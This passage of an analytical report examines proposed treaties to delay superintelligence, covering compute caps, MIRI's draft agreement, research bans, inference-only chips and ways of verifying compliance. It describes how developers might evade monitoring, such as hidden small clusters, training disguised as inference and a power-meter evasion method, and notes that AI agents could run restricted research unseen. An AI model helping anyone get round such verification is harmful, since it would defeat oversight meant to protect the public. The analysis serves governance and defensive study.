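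In this model, the effect of a freeze on compute growth depends heavily on when it starts. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, and the wait from the start of the freeze is less than twice what it would have been had compute kept growing. Laboratories keep the chips they already have and lose only those they would have bought later, and that loss takes some years to make much difference.

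A rough argument leads to the same fourfold slowdown. Suppose that about half of AI progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms, and that about half of the algorithmic progress itself depends on growing compute. A compute freeze then removes the first half and halves the second, leaving a quarter of the old speed. But the cap already bans larger training runs, so only algorithmic progress affects how long the cap lasts, and that slows by a factor of two. In the decay formula, halving the speed means taking the square root of *g*, so tenfold annual progress becomes about 3.2-fold, threefold becomes about 1.7-fold, and the cap lasts twice as long.

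Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption a freeze does more. If *E* stops growing, algorithms still improve, but at a falling rate:

r(t) = r₀ / (1 + β r₀ t), where r = ln(g)

Their forecast does not need a value for β, but a rough one can be worked out from other estimates. In the AI Futures model, ten times as much experimental compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort, and experimental compute has been growing threefold a year. β has to be about 0.35 to match the 3.5-fold annual progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. With that value, progress would slow from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year over five years of frozen compute. A 500-fold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would take about 18 years instead of five.

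Both results assume that people still do most of the research, which has become less plausible. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come about eighteen months before the milestone, so it would resemble the run with the late freeze and gain less time.

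### AI systems that do the research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 35 per cent of attempts to launch them, and people remained central to the work.

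It is harder to tell how much this speeds up the research. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster, and that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have been too bullish. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations had predicted.

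The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

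Algorithmic progress may have more than doubled in speed, which would be worse for a treaty. If larger training runs supplied half of the earlier pace and did not speed up, everything else had to triple for the total to double. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress means cubing *g*, which turns threefold a year into 27-fold. This calculation is crude because it treats benchmark points as a steady measure of progress and counts better data and post-training as algorithms. But it agrees with the impression of a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the acceleration. The newsletter thezvi quotes the employee in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

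But none of this happened under a freeze. Anthropic's compute kept growing while its agents improved, so METR's finding doesn't show how much the same agents would achieve on a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, however, and it was assessing a company that expected to get more chips. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the rise coincided with both greater use of agents and more available compute. OpenAI expects compute may become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

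In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. By the AI Futures model's conversion rate, losing that much compute reduces research effort by about 13 per cent, so the answer does not suggest that agents have doubled researchers' output. However, survey answers about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, and agents have been improving quickly.

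The AI Futures model allows for a bottleneck by limiting the gain in research effort from coding labour alone to 15-fold. This limit is high, because at the model's conversion rate a 15-fold gain has the same effect as roughly 900 times as much experimental compute, or about six years of growth at threefold a year. If agents came near the limit, they could make up for a freeze for much of a typical treaty's first decade. However, the agents would also need chips, which laboratories would have to take from experiments.

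### A breakthrough on a few chips

All these models extend existing lines of research. An older worry is that someone will find a fundamentally different learning method that takes little compute to discover and to use. It came up again in 2026, when AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter objected that if researchers may communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then give humanity more time but would not save it.

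Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 per cent, but their figure describes the scale at which past methods produced gains, and is weak evidence of how much compute is needed to invent them. The transformer is the largest scale-dependent gain on their list, and its inventors worked on eight chips. The percentage also comes from one family of methods, so it does not rule out progress from a different family.

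Once somebody knows how to build a superintelligence, engineers may well find a way to build one in a single data centre or less. Discovering the method with so little equipment is harder, because researchers would have to recognise a promising idea in models too small to show what it can do. This makes a low-compute breakthrough less likely in any given year, but doesn't rule one out. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects AI-driven research may bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If the ideas are simple and take little compute to test, AI agents could search for them under almost any limit on compute.

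### The range of decay rates

The evidence supports different rates of algorithmic progress under different treaties. The table shows how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would block a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Conditions | Yearly fall in required compute | Life of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Runs capped, chips still growing, people do most research | 3- to 10-fold | 5.7 to 2.7 years |
| Runs capped, chips still growing, AI speeds up research | 9- to 27-fold | 2.8 to 1.9 years |
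| All compute frozen, people do most research | 1.26- to 3.2-fold | 27 to 5 years |
| All compute frozen, AI speeds up research | 3- to 5-fold | 5.7 to 3.8 years |

The rates with AI assistance assume that it doubles or triples the speed of a threefold trend. Starting from tenfold would give much higher numbers, but recent estimates of tenfold may already include some of the acceleration from AI. With compute frozen, the upper rate for human research assumes half the speed of a tenfold trend. The lower rate, 1.26-fold a year, is the slower case in an illustration by a member of the AI Futures Project, in which a secret programme with 100,000 chips gains a factor of ten or a hundred in ten years. The last row assumes that a freeze also halves the speed of AI-assisted research. If agents depend more on experiments than people do, the true rate is lower.

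If a treaty signed in 2027 limits only the size of runs, it seems prudent to assume that algorithms will improve roughly ten- to thirtyfold a year, because AI already does a growing share of the research and the treaty would not stop that. If the parties also froze the supply of compute, two- to fivefold a year would be more reasonable at first, with a good chance of a slower pace later. A discovery on the scale of the transformer, a 352-fold gain, would exceed either figure and use up nearly all of a 500-fold margin at once.

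## The MIRI agreement: a cap combined with limits on research and chips

If algorithms improve thirtyfold a year, a cap on training runs stays effective for about two years. A longer-lasting treaty has to slow the improvement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by four researchers on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a fifteen-article treaty to do this. It combines a low cap with monitoring of nearly all AI chips and a ban on much AI research. The researchers thought this would be enough to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

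### The four limits

| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may give an older model more further training than this |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Runs between this level and the ban need approval and monitoring |
| Unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared, monitored facilities |

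The agreement would create an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling either body. In the monitored band, developers would have to give the CTB their training code, supervised access to their data and an estimate of the compute. Both American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site. The CTB could demand copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

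People could keep using existing models, including those larger than the cap. The 2023 draft would have banned them. MIRI's team counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall those. The post-training limit is meant to stop anyone from substantially improving existing models.

The agreement also closes the 2023 draft's loophole over arithmetic by counting operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as operations actually performed, whichever total is higher. But it has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. On a literal reading, their owner could therefore put a published model through fifty further rounds of training in a year, each too small to report, for a total of five times the post-training limit. The CTB could fix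 this by treating all further training of one model as a single run.

### Why the ban sits below existing models

When the agreement appeared, several models near the frontier had already been trained with more compute than its cap allowed. DeepSeek-V3 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the cap cost around a million dollars.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons, mainly that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict from a training run's size how accurately a model will predict text. These formulas don't show which practical abilities come with that accuracy, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the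 situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. MIRI also thought that the models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to report that they could not rule out their models giving novices real help with biological weapons.

The cap also had to allow for delay, because MIRI expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. That allowance may be too small, and the cap could already be out of date when it enters into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2027 will match the capability of a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from two years earlier, which is more compute than was used to train gpt-oss-120B. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, the 2027 run will match one of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the size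 of the largest runs of 2025.

MIRI calls the thresholds a gamble. States would be betting that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods known at signing, and that nobody can do it with 10²² FLOP and whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards. Delaying the agreement makes the first bet riskier, because more methods will be known at signing. The second depends on how well the research limits work.

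Past arms treaties have set limits below existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI agreement is milder in this respect, since the parties would keep the models they have and stop building bigger ones.

### Two years on sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters is supposed to make a secret run at the cap impractically slow. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If it spends half its capacity on useful work, it manages 9.9 × 10¹⁴, and sixteen of them need

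10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 731 days.

Two years is an optimistic estimate for a cheater. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the same run would take five years. Even two years would be longer than any known training run, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

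Better algorithms shorten training time. If they improve threefold a year, the owner of sixteen chips can match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in 244 days after one year of progress and in 81 days after two. If they improve tenfold a year, the times are 73 days and about one week. After the second year at that rate, the run takes only 10²² FLOP, and the developer no longer has to report it. With tenfold annual progress, a cheat who waited eight months for better methods before training would also finish sooner, about 13 months from now instead of 24.

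Sixteen H100s also have enough memory to run the best published models, so the agreement would let people run them without inspection. This was a small concession when such models could not do much research.

### How the agreement tries to slow the decay

The first safeguard is that officials can lower the thresholds. The CTB can propose a lower cap, a smaller size limit for unmonitored clusters or a longer list of restricted research, and in an emergency its Director-General can impose the change immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. MIRI's team sees the veto as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but either government could also use it to block the yearly cuts that the cap needs to stay effective.

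*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen states that could change thresholds by majority vote. MIRI's team moved to two members, the United States and China, because the agreement depends on them anyway and because fewer governments can agree faster. The team is probably right that neither country would let other states outvote it on the thresholds. But with two members, the limits can adapt only while both governments agree on how fast AI is advancing.

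To decide when to lower a threshold, the CTB would test models from the monitored band to see what a given amount of compute can achieve. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP kept getting better, the limits would be weakening. The CTB would also watch for new ways of prompting old models, which can improve their performance without any training. But these tests would give only a partial picture, because declared developers are allowed to use only approved methods. Someone with a much better method would have a strong reason to keep it out of the band, and the CTB's tests would then show little change while the danger grew.

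The rules on chips are meant to leave few places to use such a method. States would move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, where inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether the chips were training a model or running one. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The timetable starts with the biggest sites:

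| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The registration deadline for larger clusters falls before or around the time their owners could complete a training run at the cap. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips are the difficult case. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. In two years, a hidden cluster of 90 chips could complete five runs at the cap. MIRI's team expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably enforce the 16-chip limit.

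The research limits are the agreement's main defence against better algorithms. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the thresholds;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs, partly because a hidden data centre with efficient chips would draw less power and be harder to find.

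The CTB would class each restricted activity as either "prohibited" or "controlled", which means it may continue under supervision. Governments could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research, or let anyone under their jurisdiction do it.

The CTB would also keep a list of permitted techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist, and runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those techniques. This is one of the agreement's better ideas because inspectors would only have to check whether a new method is on the list, rather than judge how dangerous it is. An unfamiliar method would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

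Finally, Article IX would have governments keep track of researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each state would need an agency to explain the rules, punish violations and receive reports from people who accidentally make a forbidden discovery. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

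### How much the research limits have to achieve

MIRI's team says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defends it here as less intrusive than the alternative. It would mean monitoring a few thousand specialists. If algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which the team considers morally undesirable in any case.

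For the cap to keep a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today out of reach for twenty years, the compute it needs can fall by no more than a factor of 1.36 a year. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, the agreement has to slow progress by 72 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they would improve tenfold, it has to slow progress by 87 per cent. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Even with progress slowed this much, a single discovery of that size would use up more than six years of the permitted decline.

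The limits on chips would help enforce the limits on research, because inspectors would be watching every sizeable cluster. But about half of the improvements in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, so someone working in secret with sixteen could still make many discoveries. The experiments that introduced the transformer used 250 times less compute than the Monitored Threshold, so under the agreement nobody would have had to report them, and the list of permitted techniques would not have applied. Only the legal ban and the tracking of people would hinder research on that scale.

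### Who decides what is forbidden

Article VIII depends on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", which the CTB's Research Controls division would interpret. The division, where every member state has a representative, would also answer researchers' questions, set the boundary between controlled and prohibited work, and revise it as the field changes, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

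The agreement explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. It is hard to tell in advance whether research will meet that condition. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, and a committee in 2017 might well have classed their project as a harmless application. Better ways of choosing training data or adjusting weights developed for one kind of model also tend to work for others.

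The earlier version's rule, in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader and simpler. It restricted any improvement in frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That rule would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have restricted a lot of harmless work. The narrower rule is more humane but leaves more for the committee to decide.

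The committee would also face steady pressure from companies, universities and governments to permit more. If it drew the line badly, outsiders might not find out until somebody had used a permitted method to build something dangerous. A reader raised this worry soon after publication, and one author replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. In June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still did not settle where the boundary lies. The agreement presents its numbers as best guesses and leaves many definitions to annexes that negotiators would write later.

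The MIRI agreement does not specify what its central prohibition covers. Until someone specifies this, nobody can estimate whether the limits would remove 87 per cent of progress or 20 per cent. Negotiators often settle details late, and nuclear inspectors agreed many of theirs country by country after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, but that treaty's negotiators already knew which materials make a bomb.

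### How many people could do the research

MIRI's team considers the tracking feasible because it would involve few people. They added up the contributors named in the technical reports of six leading models, got 2,708, and raised this to about 5,000 to cover companies that publish no such lists. The number critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who then led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

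The wider circles include about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, around a million who work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions with basic technical knowledge of AI. Which circle matters depends on the threat. A giant training run needs hundreds of experienced engineers, and their disappearance into a secret project would be noticeable. But a new idea may need very few people, as with the transformer paper, which had eight authors. During a twenty-year halt, students who were never on a list could also learn the field from papers that are already public.

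The better argument for Article IX is that research is a social activity. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and colleagues who read their work. MIRI's team suggests that governments begin by cutting off funding and publication, and offer researchers other jobs, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. A few determined people might carry on, but human researchers without conferences, investors or large experiments would probably make much slower progress than today's industry.

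It is much less reasonable for AI systems, which already do a growing share of the research. MIRI's team wrote the agreement to take effect before AI could automate research, and judged that the models then available did not obviously speed up research much. Today's agents do not yet replace a research team, but they don't attend conferences or give interviews, and the agreement would let their owners keep running them.

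Inspectors at a declared data centre could tell that a chip was running a model, but they would find it much harder to tell what the model was working on. MIRI's team leaves open whether anyone could solve this problem. Governments could allow only approved uses of the most capable models, or switch off chips they could not check, but this would sacrifice many of the benefits that make the agreement attractive. Inspectors would not monitor clusters of sixteen chips or fewer, so people could use published models there for restricted research without being detected. Every improvement in published models before signing therefore permanently weakens the research limits, since nobody can take those models back.

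### Secret state programmes

A government that breaks the rules deliberately can shield its researchers from interviews and its laboratories from domestic police. To address this, the agreement provides for challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. A state might have to admit up to twenty inspections a year. However, each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two states most able to run a large secret programme, could each block inspections on their own territory. In the earlier version, a majority of the council could order an inspection.

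MIRI's team relies instead on the two powers spying on each other. Each would verify compliance using its own intelligence services, and the CTB would share everything it learned with both. The two powers would probably insist on this anyway, and a refused inspection would at least be a warning. Barnett adds that a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed, but also recognises that the problem exists even if everyone is honest. A state that keeps inspectors out of its classified laboratories cannot show its rival that no AI research is happening inside.

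The limits on chips are easier to inspect than the limits on research. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the rate assumed for the sixteen-chip example, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A single site with that many chips would be easy to detect from its power supply. The same chips would be very hard to find if they were spread across a thousand sites of 100 each, though slow connections between sites would make training less efficient. A small team looking for a new kind of AI might need no unusual hardware, and by the agreement's own account such a project could escape notice.

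If states find a violation, they can respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. These threats are credible against a small state, but much less so between two nuclear powers. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, but it keeps its scientists and what they have learned. MIRI's team recognises that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a rival's secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Each undetected improvement in algorithms would make the risk from a rival's project look larger.

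### The cost to safety research and free enquiry

The halt is meant to give people time to make advanced AI safe, but some of the banned research overlaps with safety research. Training models on human judgments of their answers, for example, began largely as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. An improved version might count as prohibited research. Critics who favour slow, supervised development add that, as well as time, alignment researchers need capable models to study and to use as assistants. The agreement would limit them to models that existed at signing.

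MIRI's supporters reply that safety researchers could ask for exceptions, and that the CTB could authorise a larger model if independent experts confirmed that a project needed one. The agreement allows exceptions to the training cap and explicitly mentions safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no such exemption for alignment research. An exemption would be easy to write, but deciding which projects qualified would again require separating safety research from other work, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research.

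MIRI's team also doubts that more capable assistants would solve the problem. Early human-level systems might be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with the task. The disagreement depends on whether AI can be capable enough to help with the hardest safety work while people can still control it. The agreement forbids a valuable tool if so, but otherwise its ban on larger models does little to slow safety research.

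The burden on free enquiry is more certain. Researchers would face penalties for publishing or teaching certain ideas, foreign officials would question them about their work, and governments would follow their careers for decades. A footnote suggests that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear secrets were also easier for governments to control because much of the knowledge came from their own laboratories, whereas most of the methods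 behind modern AI are in published papers.

MIRI's team answers that the present course is the greater threat to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They propose to limit abuse of the treaty through narrow powers, multilateral checks and transparency. This is a strong reply for anyone who believes that superintelligence is near. It is less reassuring about policing research for decades under unknown future governments, whose officials could extend the definition of forbidden research.

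## Limits on hardware: inference-only chips and dismantling the supply chain

The MIRI agreement relies on research limits that nobody has fully defined and that inspectors could hardly enforce against AI agents. Two other proposals rely mainly on chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The first would have manufacturers switch to chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them. The second would take apart the industry that makes advanced chips.

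Both measures address a danger that remains under a cap on training runs, because companies may keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two rival powers, finds that growth in the world's compute shortens the time available to respond to cheating, even if everyone has complied so far. With more compute, a state that makes a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner.

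### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, 26 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Manufacturers would switch from making training-capable chips, such as Nvidia's, to making inference-only chips. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived, and people would keep using existing models. The pause would last about ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other is doing so.

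The computer scientist David Krueger, another member of the team, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that inference-only chips have an advantage over ordinary export controls, because the chips can't advance the frontier even if somebody steals them or smuggles them abroad.

### How a chip can run a model but not train it

During inference, a chip multiplies the input by the model's weights, layer by layer, to produce the next token (a fragment of text). This forward pass reads the weights without changing them. Training starts with the same forward pass, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token, while inference takes about two.

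Training also needs more memory than running a finished model. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold the weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes in training, plus space for intermediate results, but only about one terabyte in use. Training depends on fast links between chips as well.

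Designers could exploit these differences by leaving out circuits that the backward pass needs, slowing the links between chips, or making the weights unchangeable. Holliday describes chips that restrict the operations required for training, and adds that makers could set them up to run only models that have passed a safety standard.

The strictest design fixes one model's weights permanently in the silicon. The Toronto start-up Taalas has already built such a chip, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. It is fast because it doesn't need to fetch weights from memory. However, it still has to move the data that builds up during a conversation, so hardwiring removes only part of the data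 movement in inference, as *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains. The HC1 is nearly as large as a single chip can be, and at the same density a model with one trillion parameters would fill about 125 of them.

Inference chips that accept any weights would be easier to misuse. The forward and backward passes both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so such a chip could in principle perform training steps disguised as inference. Most chips now sold for inference have no barrier against training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium for steady, high-volume inference, but lists both as options for frontier training.

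The market is already shifting partly towards specialised chips. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how companies now split inference between two kinds of hardware, one that processes the whole prompt at once and another that generates the answer token by token. Processing the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, much as training does, and companies generally use ordinary training-capable chips for it. An inference-only industry would need a substitute for those chips.

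Customers have had good reason to avoid chips tied to one model. The American chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes such chips, but analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* warn that the hardware becomes worthless when its model goes out of date. As Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in an article published by Mint, a pause would largely remove this objection, since the best approved model might stay the best for years.

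Fixed weights would also preserve a model's faults. If somebody discovered how to make an approved model assist with cyberattacks, its developer couldn't retrain the copies already in use. The HC1 has some writable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Developers could use adapters to correct faults, but owners could also use them to change the model in ways regulators never approved, so regulators would have to approve the adapters too.

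### Replacing the chips already in use

Factories would need time to produce the new chips, and meanwhile the old ones could still train models. Fithian's plan for the old chips starts with registering them. AI chips are expensive capital goods, and companies create records when they make them, sell them and claim tax deductions for them. Krueger reports that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

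Owners could use the registered chips for inference until replacements arrived. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, one option for a temporary pause is a similar rule, under which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference. The difficulty is checking that they do, and Fithian says the tools for this are still under development. The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would want at least one of three safeguards:

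- proof of what the chips are doing that covers more than 95 per cent of their computation;
- wiping their memory every few minutes;
- recomputing their outputs strictly enough to leave almost no room for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

A later experiment is more encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter installed outside the chips could detect training hidden within declared inference. The meter detected most hidden runs within a day. The best evasion method found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. Power metering works only at sites that inspectors know about, and only on training in which the chips work in step.

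The size of a frontier run makes cheating harder to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. A developer cheating on that scale would have to pretend for months to be running a profitable inference business.

To control new chips, governments would use the few suppliers that chipmakers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced circuits, and a single German firm, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. Governments could refuse these supplies to any plant that didn't admit inspectors. The inspectors would have to examine designs as well as count chips, because inference-only chips need the same machines as the forbidden kind.

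Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Preserves would reduce the harm to science, but if the treaty failed, a host government that seized one with 100,000 chips could start a frontier run almost at once. Several small sites in different countries would be safer than one large site.

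### Why hardware limits erode more slowly

Limiting hardware stops the growth in training-capable chips, which a cap on training runs allows, and probably slows algorithmic progress too. A hardware limit also holds until somebody assembles enough leftover or illegal chips, whereas a cap fails as soon as an ordinary company can legally reach the forbidden capability.

Hardware limits also reduce the overhang of unused compute that worries the AI Futures Project, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Inference-only chips that pile up during a pause couldn't train the next model, and chips with fixed weights couldn't even run it, but unused methods would still accumulate.

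Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday estimate that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They concede that efficiency gains would make cheating easier to hide.

Suppose that the world has the equivalent of 30 million H100s when the pause begins, a round number chosen for illustration. If inspectors miss 0.1 per cent, 30,000 chips stay hidden. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they can perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A secret project waits nine years for better methods, then trains for one year. The pause lasts the full decade only if the compute needed falls by less than

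g = (R / H)^(1/9) a year,

where *R* is the compute that the forbidden capability needs today and *H* is what the hidden chips can perform in a year.

| Hidden chips | Highest tolerable *g* if the capability needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Highest tolerable *g* if it needs 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (0.01 per cent) | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 30,000 (0.1 per cent) | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 300,000 (1 per cent) | 1.03-fold | 1.7-fold |

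With all compute frozen, algorithms might at first improve two- to fivefold a year and more slowly later. A decade is therefore plausible if superintelligence needs about a hundred times as much compute as the largest run now possible, and if inspectors find nearly every chip. If 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is enough and algorithms improve twofold a year, the same 30,000 chips would need less than five years, including the year of training. In one respect the calculation overstates what a cheat could do, because it puts all the hidden chips in one project and ignores losses from slow connections between sites.

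Governments would have to collect and destroy old chips, because the chips would take far too long to wear out. Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s lists 148 chip faults and 72 memory faults in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart. Even if 9 per cent failed for good every year, 39 per cent would remain after a decade. If algorithms improved twofold a year, a hidden stock of chips would become 1.8 times as useful each year, even with those losses.

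Smuggled chips make the census harder. MIRI estimates that 100,000 to a million H100s have been smuggled into China, at least three times the 30,000 in the example. People who bought chips illegally have more reason than most to keep them off a register, but an amnesty for owners who came forward might recover many of them.

Rival manufacturing is a slower threat. According to Fithian, China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own and can build the second-best kind of lithography machine, but it still needs foreign components. He thinks either power would find it very hard to build a full supply chain secretly while the other's intelligence services were looking for one. If a major power openly refused to join, the others could only slow it down. China would start from behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are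 six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American advances.

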